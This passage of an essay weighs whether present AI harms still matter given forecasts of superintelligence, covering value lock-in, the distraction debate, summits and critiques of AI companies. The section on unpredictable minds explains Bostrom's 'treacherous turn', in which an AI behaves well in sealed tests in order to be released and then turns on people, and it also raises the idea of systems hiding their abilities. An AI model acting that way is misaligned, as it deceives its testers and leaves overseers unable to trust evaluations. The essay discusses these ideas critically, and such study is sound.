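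Amodei also counts human institutions among the limits. Many are inefficient or harmful, but they are hard to change while respecting the law and people's habits. This matters for ordinary concerns because resolving many of them, unlike curing cancer, doesn't depend on a discovery. Mass surveillance, for example, continues because a government wants it, and giving that government more capable AI would probably make the surveillance more thorough.

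OpenAI also treats institutional reform as work that people need to do before superintelligence arrives. In April 2026 it published a 13-page paper on rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day in preparation for superintelligence, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. This preparation would be unnecessary if superintelligence were going to settle such questions by itself.

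### Harm before the change

Suppose a faulty benefits system wrongly refuses payments to 100 people a year and will run for another 20 years unless somebody repairs it, making 2,000 wrongful refusals in total. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI removes the problem after year 10, whether by making everyone rich, replacing the system or killing everybody. The first 1,000 refusals happen regardless. The other 1,000 happen with a probability of 70 per cent, which adds an expected 700. The expected total is therefore 1,700 refusals, so the case for repair is still 85 per cent as strong as it would be if AI were certain not to remove the problem.

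If the change has probability *p* of coming after *T* of the *N* years, the remaining share is 1 − *p*(1 − *T*/*N*). The table applies this formula to several forecasts and assumes that an immediate repair costs $1 million.

| Chance that AI removes the problem | Expected cases without repair | Share of the case for repair that remains | Cost per person spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100% | $500 |
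| 30% after year 10 | 1,700 | 85% | $588 |
| 50% after year 3 | 1,150 | 57.5% | $870 |
| 100% after year 10 | 1,000 | 50% | $1,000 |
| 100% after year 3 | 300 | 15% | $3,333 |

The third row roughly matches Christiano's odds of a takeover if development continues at full speed, assuming a takeover would end the problem. Even on that forecast, more than half of the case for repair remains. The concern becomes strictly moot only if the change is certain and comes before the repair can take effect, as in the last row if the repair took three years. No forecaster has good grounds for that much confidence. A government that waits for AI to fix the system also takes a gamble, since on the original figures there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will not fix it and all 2,000 people will lose their payments.

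Extinction wouldn't cancel the earlier harm. A claimant who can't pay her rent in 2027 loses her home that year, whether or not anyone is alive ten years later. Similarly, doctors still treat a dying patient's pain even though the patient has little time left.

If the world will soon end or change beyond recognition, work whose benefits come late is worth less. Cutting emissions mostly limits warming decades from now, so someone who expects such a change by 2035 has less reason to do it. But stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice helps people this year. Expecting a transformed world soon is therefore a reason to rank ordinary concerns by how soon action would help, and some concerns that people call trivial would move up.

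### Minds that nobody can predict

If the world after year 10 is entirely unforeseeable, nobody can know that the repair will be useless there. The repair's unknown good and bad effects plausibly cancel out, like those of a shopping trip, which leaves the benefit to the first 1,000 people. The claim that the future is unknowable also contradicts the claim that AI will have fixed the climate.

But unpredictability might also undermine moral judgement. A superintelligence might understand so much more than people do that people could no longer tell whether its actions were good or bad. The legal scholar John Danaher (2015) explores this worry in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, which compares Bostrom's reasoning with an argument in the philosophy of religion.

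A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Much suffering seems to serve no such good, as when a deer burns to death in a forest fire that nobody sees. Some philosophers infer that such suffering probably is pointless, and therefore that God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists believe in God but doubt that people can understand God's reasons, so they reject the inference that suffering is pointless because it seems so.

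Danaher finds the same move in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's critics suggest testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that a clever system with hostile goals would behave well during the tests to get out, then turn on people once they could no longer stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn". Here too, people can't infer how things are from how they seem, because they are dealing with a mind that can think much further ahead than they can.

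Critics argue that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis, meaning that sceptical theists should be unable to decide what to do. Anyone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death should obviously help. But if any suffering might serve a good that people can't understand, then for all the sceptical theist knows, rescuing the child would prevent that good. Defenders deny that paralysis follows, and Danaher takes no side.

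A machine that can hide its abilities might already be doing so, and Danaher raises this suspicion about IBM's quiz-playing Watson and Google's self-driving car. One response is that the suspicion is absurd, so Bostrom should revise the idea behind it. On this view, engineers reasonably rely on past tests, just as everyone relies on the sun to rise tomorrow. The opposite response is that Bostrom is right but not worried enough, and that people should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but asks both sides to settle how plausible a possibility must be before anyone should take it seriously.

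The comparison with the sunrise is weak because, unlike the sun, a hostile system that understood its tests would have a motive to deceive. The suspicion also seems absurd largely because of examples like Watson, which would never have plotted against anyone. It is less absurd when it concerns agents that can do hours of research. This doesn't make tests worthless, but they are better evidence about a system too weak to deceive its testers than about one that could.

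Whichever response is right, the paralysis doesn't extend to how we judge today's benefit refusals. Danaher observes that belief in God affects how believers understand almost everything, while belief in a possible superintelligence affects only how people deal with AI. A believer who sees a child suffer has to ask why God allows it. No superintelligence is overseeing those refusals for reasons of its own, so they are as wrong as they seem. Danaher also points out that anyone who accepts the treacherous turn can't treat an AI's short-term benefits as proof that it is good in the long run. People who fear deception therefore have especially little reason to leave a problem for a superintelligence to solve.

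### How values could become permanent

The benefits example assumes that the world after the change does not depend on the world before it. Value lock-in is the opposite possibility. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set, whether the result is beautiful or deformed. The blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes this comparison but calls its assumptions contentious, including that society is relatively easy to shape now and will be rigid later.

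*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes one way that values and institutions could become fixed. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and examines what a government or alliance that dominated the world could do with it.

The institution would first have to preserve its values exactly. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the Bible's authors, for example, what they think of a new technology. An AI that had studied the founders' wishes in detail, or a working copy of a founder's brain, could answer such questions indefinitely. Storing several copies of the data would protect against errors. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies fails about three times in 10,000, and among five about once in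 100,000.

The institution would then need staff who carried out those values faithfully. AI systems could replace human officials and soldiers, who have aims of their own. Experience might gradually change an AI's goals, so the institution could periodically run a fresh copy of the original AI to check the others. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

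Finally, the institution would have to prevent disruption. Regimes have fallen to invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, lasted twelve. A world government would have no foreign enemies, its AI leaders wouldn't age, and its AI army wouldn't mutiny. New technology couldn't upset the order either once everything important had been invented.

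Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They are less sure about keeping the AI staff faithful than about the other two steps. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, not that anyone will attempt it.

MacAskill also describes ways that values or power could become locked in without a world government. People might choose their children's preferences, or edit their own minds so that no evidence could ever change a favourite belief. The first settlers of other star systems might hold them forever if defence in space is much easier than attack. Rulers also needn't start with permanent power. If they can secure ten years in office, they can use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable.

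### Why present institutions could matter more

If a transformation preserves values, the values that powerful people hold at the time will matter for as long as the transformed world lasts. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, whose liberal ideas have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AI-run institutions on those ideas, decisions made in the eighteenth century could shape the very distant future.

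The exact rules of a benefits system are very unlikely to survive into a world where machines do all the work, but a more general rule might, such as a ban on appeals against automated decisions. Suppose that leaving the system unrepaired adds a one-in-1,000 chance that such a rule lasts for 10,000 years and wrongs 100 people a year. That adds an expected 1,000 cases to the 1,700. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the calculation shares the weaknesses of every expected-value argument about the far future. But it shows that a transformation can strengthen the case for repair as well as weaken it.

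The prospect of a transformed world adds more importance to some ordinary concerns than to others. A self-driving car that misidentifies a pedestrian does terrible harm, but engineers can correct the software, and the error is unlikely to shape the next thousand years. Surveillance, control of the most powerful AI systems and the right to challenge official decisions could matter for much longer, because they influence who holds power, who can object and whose values would last.

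### Whether values would really stay fixed

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal machines would keep the same values for ever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson 2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age as people do, but programmers keep changing it and it still decays. Locking in values would also require one power to take over the world. Hanson thinks the only adequate explanation MacAskill gives for how that could happen is a sudden intelligence explosion, which Hanson considers unlikely.

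Fresh copies of an original AI partly answer the first point, since they could check on its successors, while no firm can bring back its founders to do the same. The second is harder to answer. MacAskill now argues that even a gradual lead could become decisive, because AI progress would compound, but that too depends on a strong feedback loop. Even ending old age might change less than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg estimating that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only four years longer on average. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

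Ordinary concerns still matter even if Hanson is right and today's institutions lose their special influence over the far future. A later transformation wouldn't undo the wrongs that the benefits system does to people before it, and a world whose values keep changing will still need people to correct its mistakes.

A more hopeful objection is that people will find better values later, with help from machines. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that to have an ethics of its own, an AI would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu denies that current language models do this, but suggests that people could learn from the moral principles of an AI that did, much as professional Go players have learned from moves that the program AlphaGo discovered.

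People might not need to agree on values. Forethought's *Better Futures* describes a bargain in which most people turn the Milky Way into a comfortable utopia while a minority with more ambitious values takes the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. But threats could ruin such bargains, because a group that didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from a group that did. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the best moral view.

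People therefore have to protect the conditions that would let them develop better values later. Moral progress often requires open debate, and a dictator can avoid ever hearing an opposing argument. A surveillance system that silences critics harms them now and makes it harder to discover that the government's values are wrong. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society after AGI would look like, which is a good reason not to make anybody's current ideal permanent.

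MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend centuries debating values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce such a pause could itself freeze values. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox", where people may have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open to change.

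## Does talk of a singularity draw attention away from present harms?

Keeping a society open to correction takes attention, money and new laws, all of which are in short supply. According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk from AI regularly crowds out present harms, as when a newspaper gives its front page to a warning about extinction and has no room there for a story about a faulty benefits system. Even someone who ranks extinction above every other concern could accept this argument.

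### Blind spots and falling skies

Years before ChatGPT, Crawford and Calo (2016) warned in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Hospitals, courts and employers relied on such systems, but there was no agreed method for assessing their lasting effects on people.

One of Crawford and Calo's examples is a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, even though asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, and the program classed them as low risk. Finding an error like this requires studying the hospital as well as the software. Crawford and Calo wanted governments,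 foundations and companies to pay for much more of that work.

They didn't measure whether talk of a singularity distracts people from present harms, and one of their observations counts against that claim. They wrote that many researchers who rejected the idea of a singularity still supported putting fairly untested systems into hospitals and courts. Something other than fear of superintelligence must have led those researchers to overlook the risks.

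The dispute became public in 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature*'s editorial that June argued that such warnings fuel a race between countries, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that they let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In its closing lines, which Price and Connelly quote, the editorial calls "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

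In *AI and the falling sky*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) give a longer version of this argument. They begin with a Buddhist tale about a hare that mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede. They think people amplify existential risk and give it too much weight because it makes such good headlines. In their view, this draws attention away from biased algorithms, chatbots that state falsehoods convincingly, lost creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. It also draws attention away from the good that AI could do, such as speeding up the search for new antibiotics, and from existential risks unrelated to AI. They argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI because it might end civilisation while doing little about nuclear weapons or drug-resistant infections.

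Their conclusion is milder than *Nature*'s. They want a "wide-angle lens", taking existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. Brauner and Chan (2023) hold a position close to this in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They accept the danger and want people to discuss present harms too. The blog post that accompanied the article, BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), is sharper. It rejects directing "our gaze to the distant future" as a remedy and recommends working with the communities that AI already harms.

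Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,600 scientists as evidence that present harms trouble people. In it, 69 per cent worried that AI tools encourage reliance on patterns without understanding, and 58 per cent that the tools can entrench bias. These answers count against the claim that existential risk had diverted attention, since the scientists gave them in the same year as the extinction statement. But the survey asked about AI in science, so few of them would have thought of extinction anyway.

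In a Noema essay, Blake Richards and colleagues suggest how talk of a singularity could divert attention from present harms. People and institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can fixate on one subject. This is plausible, but the lost attention could come from sport or tax policy rather than from other problems with AI. Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. An alarming story about AI might also make readers more curious about other problems with AI.

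Some recent critics argue differently. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) concludes that existential-risk claims lack empirical support, so governments should put demonstrable harms first. If that were right, existential risk would deserve less attention than it gets, but it wouldn't follow that this attention had been taken away from people working on bias.

### Four alleged effects

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument formally to test each step. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects,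 it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract from them follows logically, so whether the argument is sound depends on whether both premises are true.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. The table gives their answers.

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
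|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. Money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners also take part | Unlikely. Executives already had power and resources | It could, but firms in many industries lobby for self-regulation |
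| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence | Unlikely. Companies seem to use other strategies | To some extent, if companies also played down current harms |
| Politicians write laws for future systems | The evidence suggests not | The evidence suggests not | In principle |

They also dispute the second premise, arguing that the total amount of attention and resources isn't always fixed. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Overall, they find the claims behind the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

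Six of the article's seven authors list affiliations only with universities, a business school or a military academy. The seventh, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute is a leading source of the talk that the article largely clears of distracting from present harms. This connection doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to check the examples, several of which are weak. To show that companies care about present harms, the article cites Google's chief executive, who called biased output from the company's image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline, but a single incident is little evidence of how companies usually present AI.

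The article's political examples are dated. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. It also cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risks in September 2025.

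The reconstruction also leaves out the most direct way that talk of extinction could distract from present harms. It could draw journalists, researchers or grants away from bias without raising investment, empowering executives or changing any bill. Someone could therefore reject all four alleged effects and still believe that such talk is a distraction.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence about individual readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and preregistered them by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

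In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various harms. They then suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

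The next table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large. The adjustment accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
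| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

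People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so the headlines clearly had some effect. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, though only one is significant after adjustment. If the distraction argument were true of individual readers, these estimates should have been negative. In Study 3, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

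The exception is Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The fall was significant before the adjustment and narrowly missed the threshold afterwards. Perhaps harms such as bias seem smaller when compared with extinction, as the distraction argument would predict. Study 3, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 is outside its plausible range. A smaller fall is harder to exclude, since the simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. When reporting their results, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than the flat denial in their title and introduction.

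The experiments measure how readers react, and a participant who rates their worry about extinction at ten can also rate bias at ten. An editor with one front page, a foundation with a fixed sum for AI, or a parliament with little time has to divide what it has between the two. If extinction crowded out biased hiring in a newspaper, readers would never see the story about hiring. The experiments didn't test this, because the control group had nothing to read and so no story was replaced.

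Participants also read only five headlines, and only once. Years of such coverage might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing it. Editors, grant-makers and legislators make the decisions that matter most, and they may pay more attention to colleagues, lobbyists and a few famous scientists than to the average reader. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the distraction claim as still contested in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, their review of research on how people perceive AI. They point out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding, regulation and agenda-setting (the media's influence over which subjects the public considers important).

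### When people have to choose

A method from market research makes people choose between concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to test 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. This kept people from rating every message as important, and their almost 16,000 answers produced a ranking.

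Jobs ranked first of the six themes, and children also did very well. Existential risk ranked last overall and was last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health average, so a theme's rank depends partly on how well its three messages were written. But jobs and children did well however the messages framed them.

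Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand laws against the risks of AI, including extinction, so the result was inconvenient for them. To explain it, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Internet search data fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Two years of warnings about extinction evidently hadn't stopped the public from responding to a present harm.

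The messages competed to move people to act, for instance by signing a petition, rather than for space in a newspaper. An unpopular subject can still dominate a government's agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions largely determine policy. Their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that AI was such an issue, ranking below war, climate change and unemployment.

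### After the warnings of 2023

If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, there should be signs of this from the spring of 2023. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for such signs later that year in policy, internet searches, social media, funding and the history of environmentalism. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on this analysis.

Biden's order dealt with present harms at length, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. Grunewald also estimated how interest in each topic changed with interest in existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects he found were small, and he couldn't distinguish them from zero. Searches for copyright fell somewhat as interest in existential risk rose, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice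 League, which campaigns against biased AI, increased by about as much. On Twitter, well-known critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast as before.

The funding figures are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, so they may have decided on some of this money before the warnings. But the funding has continued. In October 2025 another group of ten foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, committed $500 million over five years to making AI serve people and communities.

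The environmental comparison is the loosest of the five. Climate change, like existential risk, is global and partly a matter of forecasts, while air pollution kills people now. Rich countries have continued to clean up their air while worrying about the climate. No one knows whether they would have done so faster without that worry, and the same difficulty affects the other four comparisons. Interest in everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT appeared, so even if interest in bias rose, it might have risen more without the talk of extinction.

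Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak and came to think the dispute was unimportant. He reasoned that if people agreed on how large the risks were, they would stop arguing about which one was the distraction. Such agreement would settle how much attention each risk deserves, but it wouldn't ensure that each risk gets it. The members of the imaginary committee agreed about what was important, but they held the hearings that attracted the press and let their bill on chatbots and children lapse.

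### News coverage

Newspapers wrote far more about present harms than about extinction, even in the years around the 2023 warnings. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from about 16,000 English-language news stories, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks made up 50.6 per cent of the coverage and existential risks 7.24 per cent. Legal risks, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking also received more coverage than existential risks, and only environmental risks received less.

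By these figures, present harms would have lost at most roughly 7 per cent of the coverage, even if every mention of existential risk had replaced a mention of a present harm. But paywalls and dead links kept out most of the articles that the researchers had found, and a front-page story counts the same as a paragraph on page 20. The sample also ends two years before Christiano's warnings in Toronto, and the proportions may have changed since.

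If anything, newspapers seem to focus more on tangible harms than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news stories with the academic papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. Misinformation ranks seventh in the papers, 46 per cent of which mention it, but is more prominent in the news.

### Research papers and company rules

Academic publishing looks at first like the clearest case of crowding out. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and as ethics if it was mainly about harm to people and groups. Over that period, safety grew from 34 papers a year to 1,282, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of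 each year's papers, and it overtook ethics in 2025.

But the number of ethics papers also grew, from 318 to 1,213. Although the conferences were expanding rapidly, the ethics share rose from 4.6 per cent in 2020 to 6.0 per cent in 2025. Papers that focus on race also grew faster than the conferences, from 17 to 69. If safety research displaced other work, it was mostly other computer science. The machine-learning and language conferences may be an exception, because the share of ethics papers there fell to 4.2 per cent.

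Safety research is also not the same thing as talk of a singularity. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers are about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with controlling hostile systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. But many people who study the insides of models hope to prevent a takeover, so singularity scenarios influence more research than those 28 papers.

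Silva and Oduro mainly object to who is left out of safety research. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this gap follows from the definitions, which assign most work on social bias to ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, and found that only three describe racial harm as a safety issue. Papers rarely do so even when safety measures cause the harm, as when filters for abusive language work badly for speakers of African American English.

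The same boundary appears in leading AI companies' own rules. These frameworks typically require a company to act when a model could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape control. According to Silva and Oduro, most don't require action when a model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment. The chip-maker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Companies may deal with bias under other policies, but the documents they can use to stop a release mostly concern catastrophe. This is better evidence for the distraction argument than any count of papers. But it doesn't establish that companies would have required action on bias if nobody had worried about takeover, because they might then have written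 no frameworks at all.

Focusing on some present harms also draws attention away from others. According to *Brainrot* (2026), corporate initiatives and technical papers have focused on other AI risks and neglected addiction, lost skills and mental health. Some of these neglected harms led the public to search for "AI regulation" in 2025.

### Laws

Silva and Oduro also blame AI safety for shifting politics away from harms that affect the public now, and cite recent measures in California and New York. The California law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, does focus on catastrophic risks from the largest models. But two weeks later he signed another, passed by the legislature in the same session, that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide and to protect children who use their products. One state doesn't settle the matter,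 but California shows that a legislature can pass both kinds of AI law.

Plaintiffs decide which disputes to bring to court, so they can sue over present harms while others are still discussing superintelligence. In 2026, for example, states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The distraction argument has stronger support from the first international AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Summit. Of four round tables on risk, three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers denied that they were belittling bias or job losses, and said that existing international processes and national governments could handle those better. This is a reasonable division of labour, since one country can regulate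 its own hiring software but can't prevent a takeover that begins abroad. Still, present harms got the smaller part of the two days that heads of government gave to AI.

Later summits changed that order of priorities. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, took "people, planet and progress" as its motto and had seven themes. Catastrophic risk, the main subject 27 months earlier, was now part of one theme, safe and trusted AI. The others included skills, inclusion, science and wider access to computing power.

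Attention can therefore move away from catastrophe too, but in this case more of it went to AI's economic opportunities than to present harms. In Paris the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain then declined to sign a final statement that called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. A government eager for growth and investment has reasons to neglect both biased software and hostile superintelligence, so people who worry about one may have been wrong to see the other as the main competitor for attention.

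Extinction gets about 7 per cent of the coverage of AI's harms and comes last in message tests, but this doesn't by itself show that something has crowded it out, because it may never have interested most people very much. The advice that Trippenbach and colleagues give to campaigners who fear extinction is a clearer case of diversion. They recommend talking to the public about jobs and children instead, in the hope that people who mobilise over these will support broader measures against AI's risks. If campaigners follow this advice, the public will hear less about extinction because the people most afraid of it have chosen to talk about other things. Voters may then get the protection they ask for, such as a law on chatbots for children, which would do little to stop a system capable of taking over.

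## Who gains when the debate is about superintelligence?

Campaigners may choose to say less about extinction, but in 2026 the people who run the largest AI companies repeatedly warned that they might lose control of what they were building. They also expect to make a lot of money from it, so some critics see talk of superintelligence mainly as a source of power for those companies.

### How warnings could help the companies

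James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, gives the fullest recent version of this critique in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). He argues that a company that warns about superintelligence also makes itself look impressive, because a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Investors may then overlook ordinary measures such as profit, and the people who build the product seem to be the natural experts on how to control it. O'Sullivan describes executives who pose as humanity's "reluctant guardians" and use that role to justify huge investment, light regulation and leaving decisions to a few people.

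He also thinks that forecasts of superintelligence are partly self-fulfilling. Since the middle of the last century, researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades", which is near enough to justify investing now but too distant for anyone to be held to it soon. Money goes to the companies that pursue the goal, and young researchers follow it, leaving less money and fewer researchers for other kinds of AI. Private investors keep the gains if the breakthroughs come, but the public is left with much of the cost if they don't. The decades of missed dates are a poor guide to 2026, when AI agents already do hours of research unaided, but the point about money holds even if the forecast is right.

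Talk about what AI will do can also obscure who decides how it is used. O'Sullivan writes that handheld devices in Amazon's warehouses set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. Managers chose that arrangement and could change it, which is easy to forget when debating whether machines will abolish work altogether.

O'Sullivan's best evidence that companies drop talk of superintelligence when it gets in their way is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman then returned, and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it was never about saving humanity. The episode shows that the board couldn't restrain the company against the wishes of its staff and main funder, but it reveals little about why anyone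 there had warned of extinction. His evidence that governments concentrate on future systems is weaker. He cites Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked eleven months earlier. The measured effects of talk about superintelligence on attention and law-making are also mixed.

In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argue that "boosters", who promise abundance, and "doomers", who predict extinction, both assume that AI is immensely powerful and bound to arrive. Companies selling AI gain from that assumption whether it comes with a promise or a warning. Bender and Hanna want people to ask what a particular product automates, how well it works and who benefits. Those are good questions for a hospital choosing software, but boosters and doomers may share their assumption because it is correct.

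### The TESCREAL ideologies

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why anyone wants to build a superintelligent machine, and they trace the goal to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists. Singularitarians work towards a singularity that goes well, and modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. "Rationalism" here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, much of it about AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible by calculating the results of their choices.

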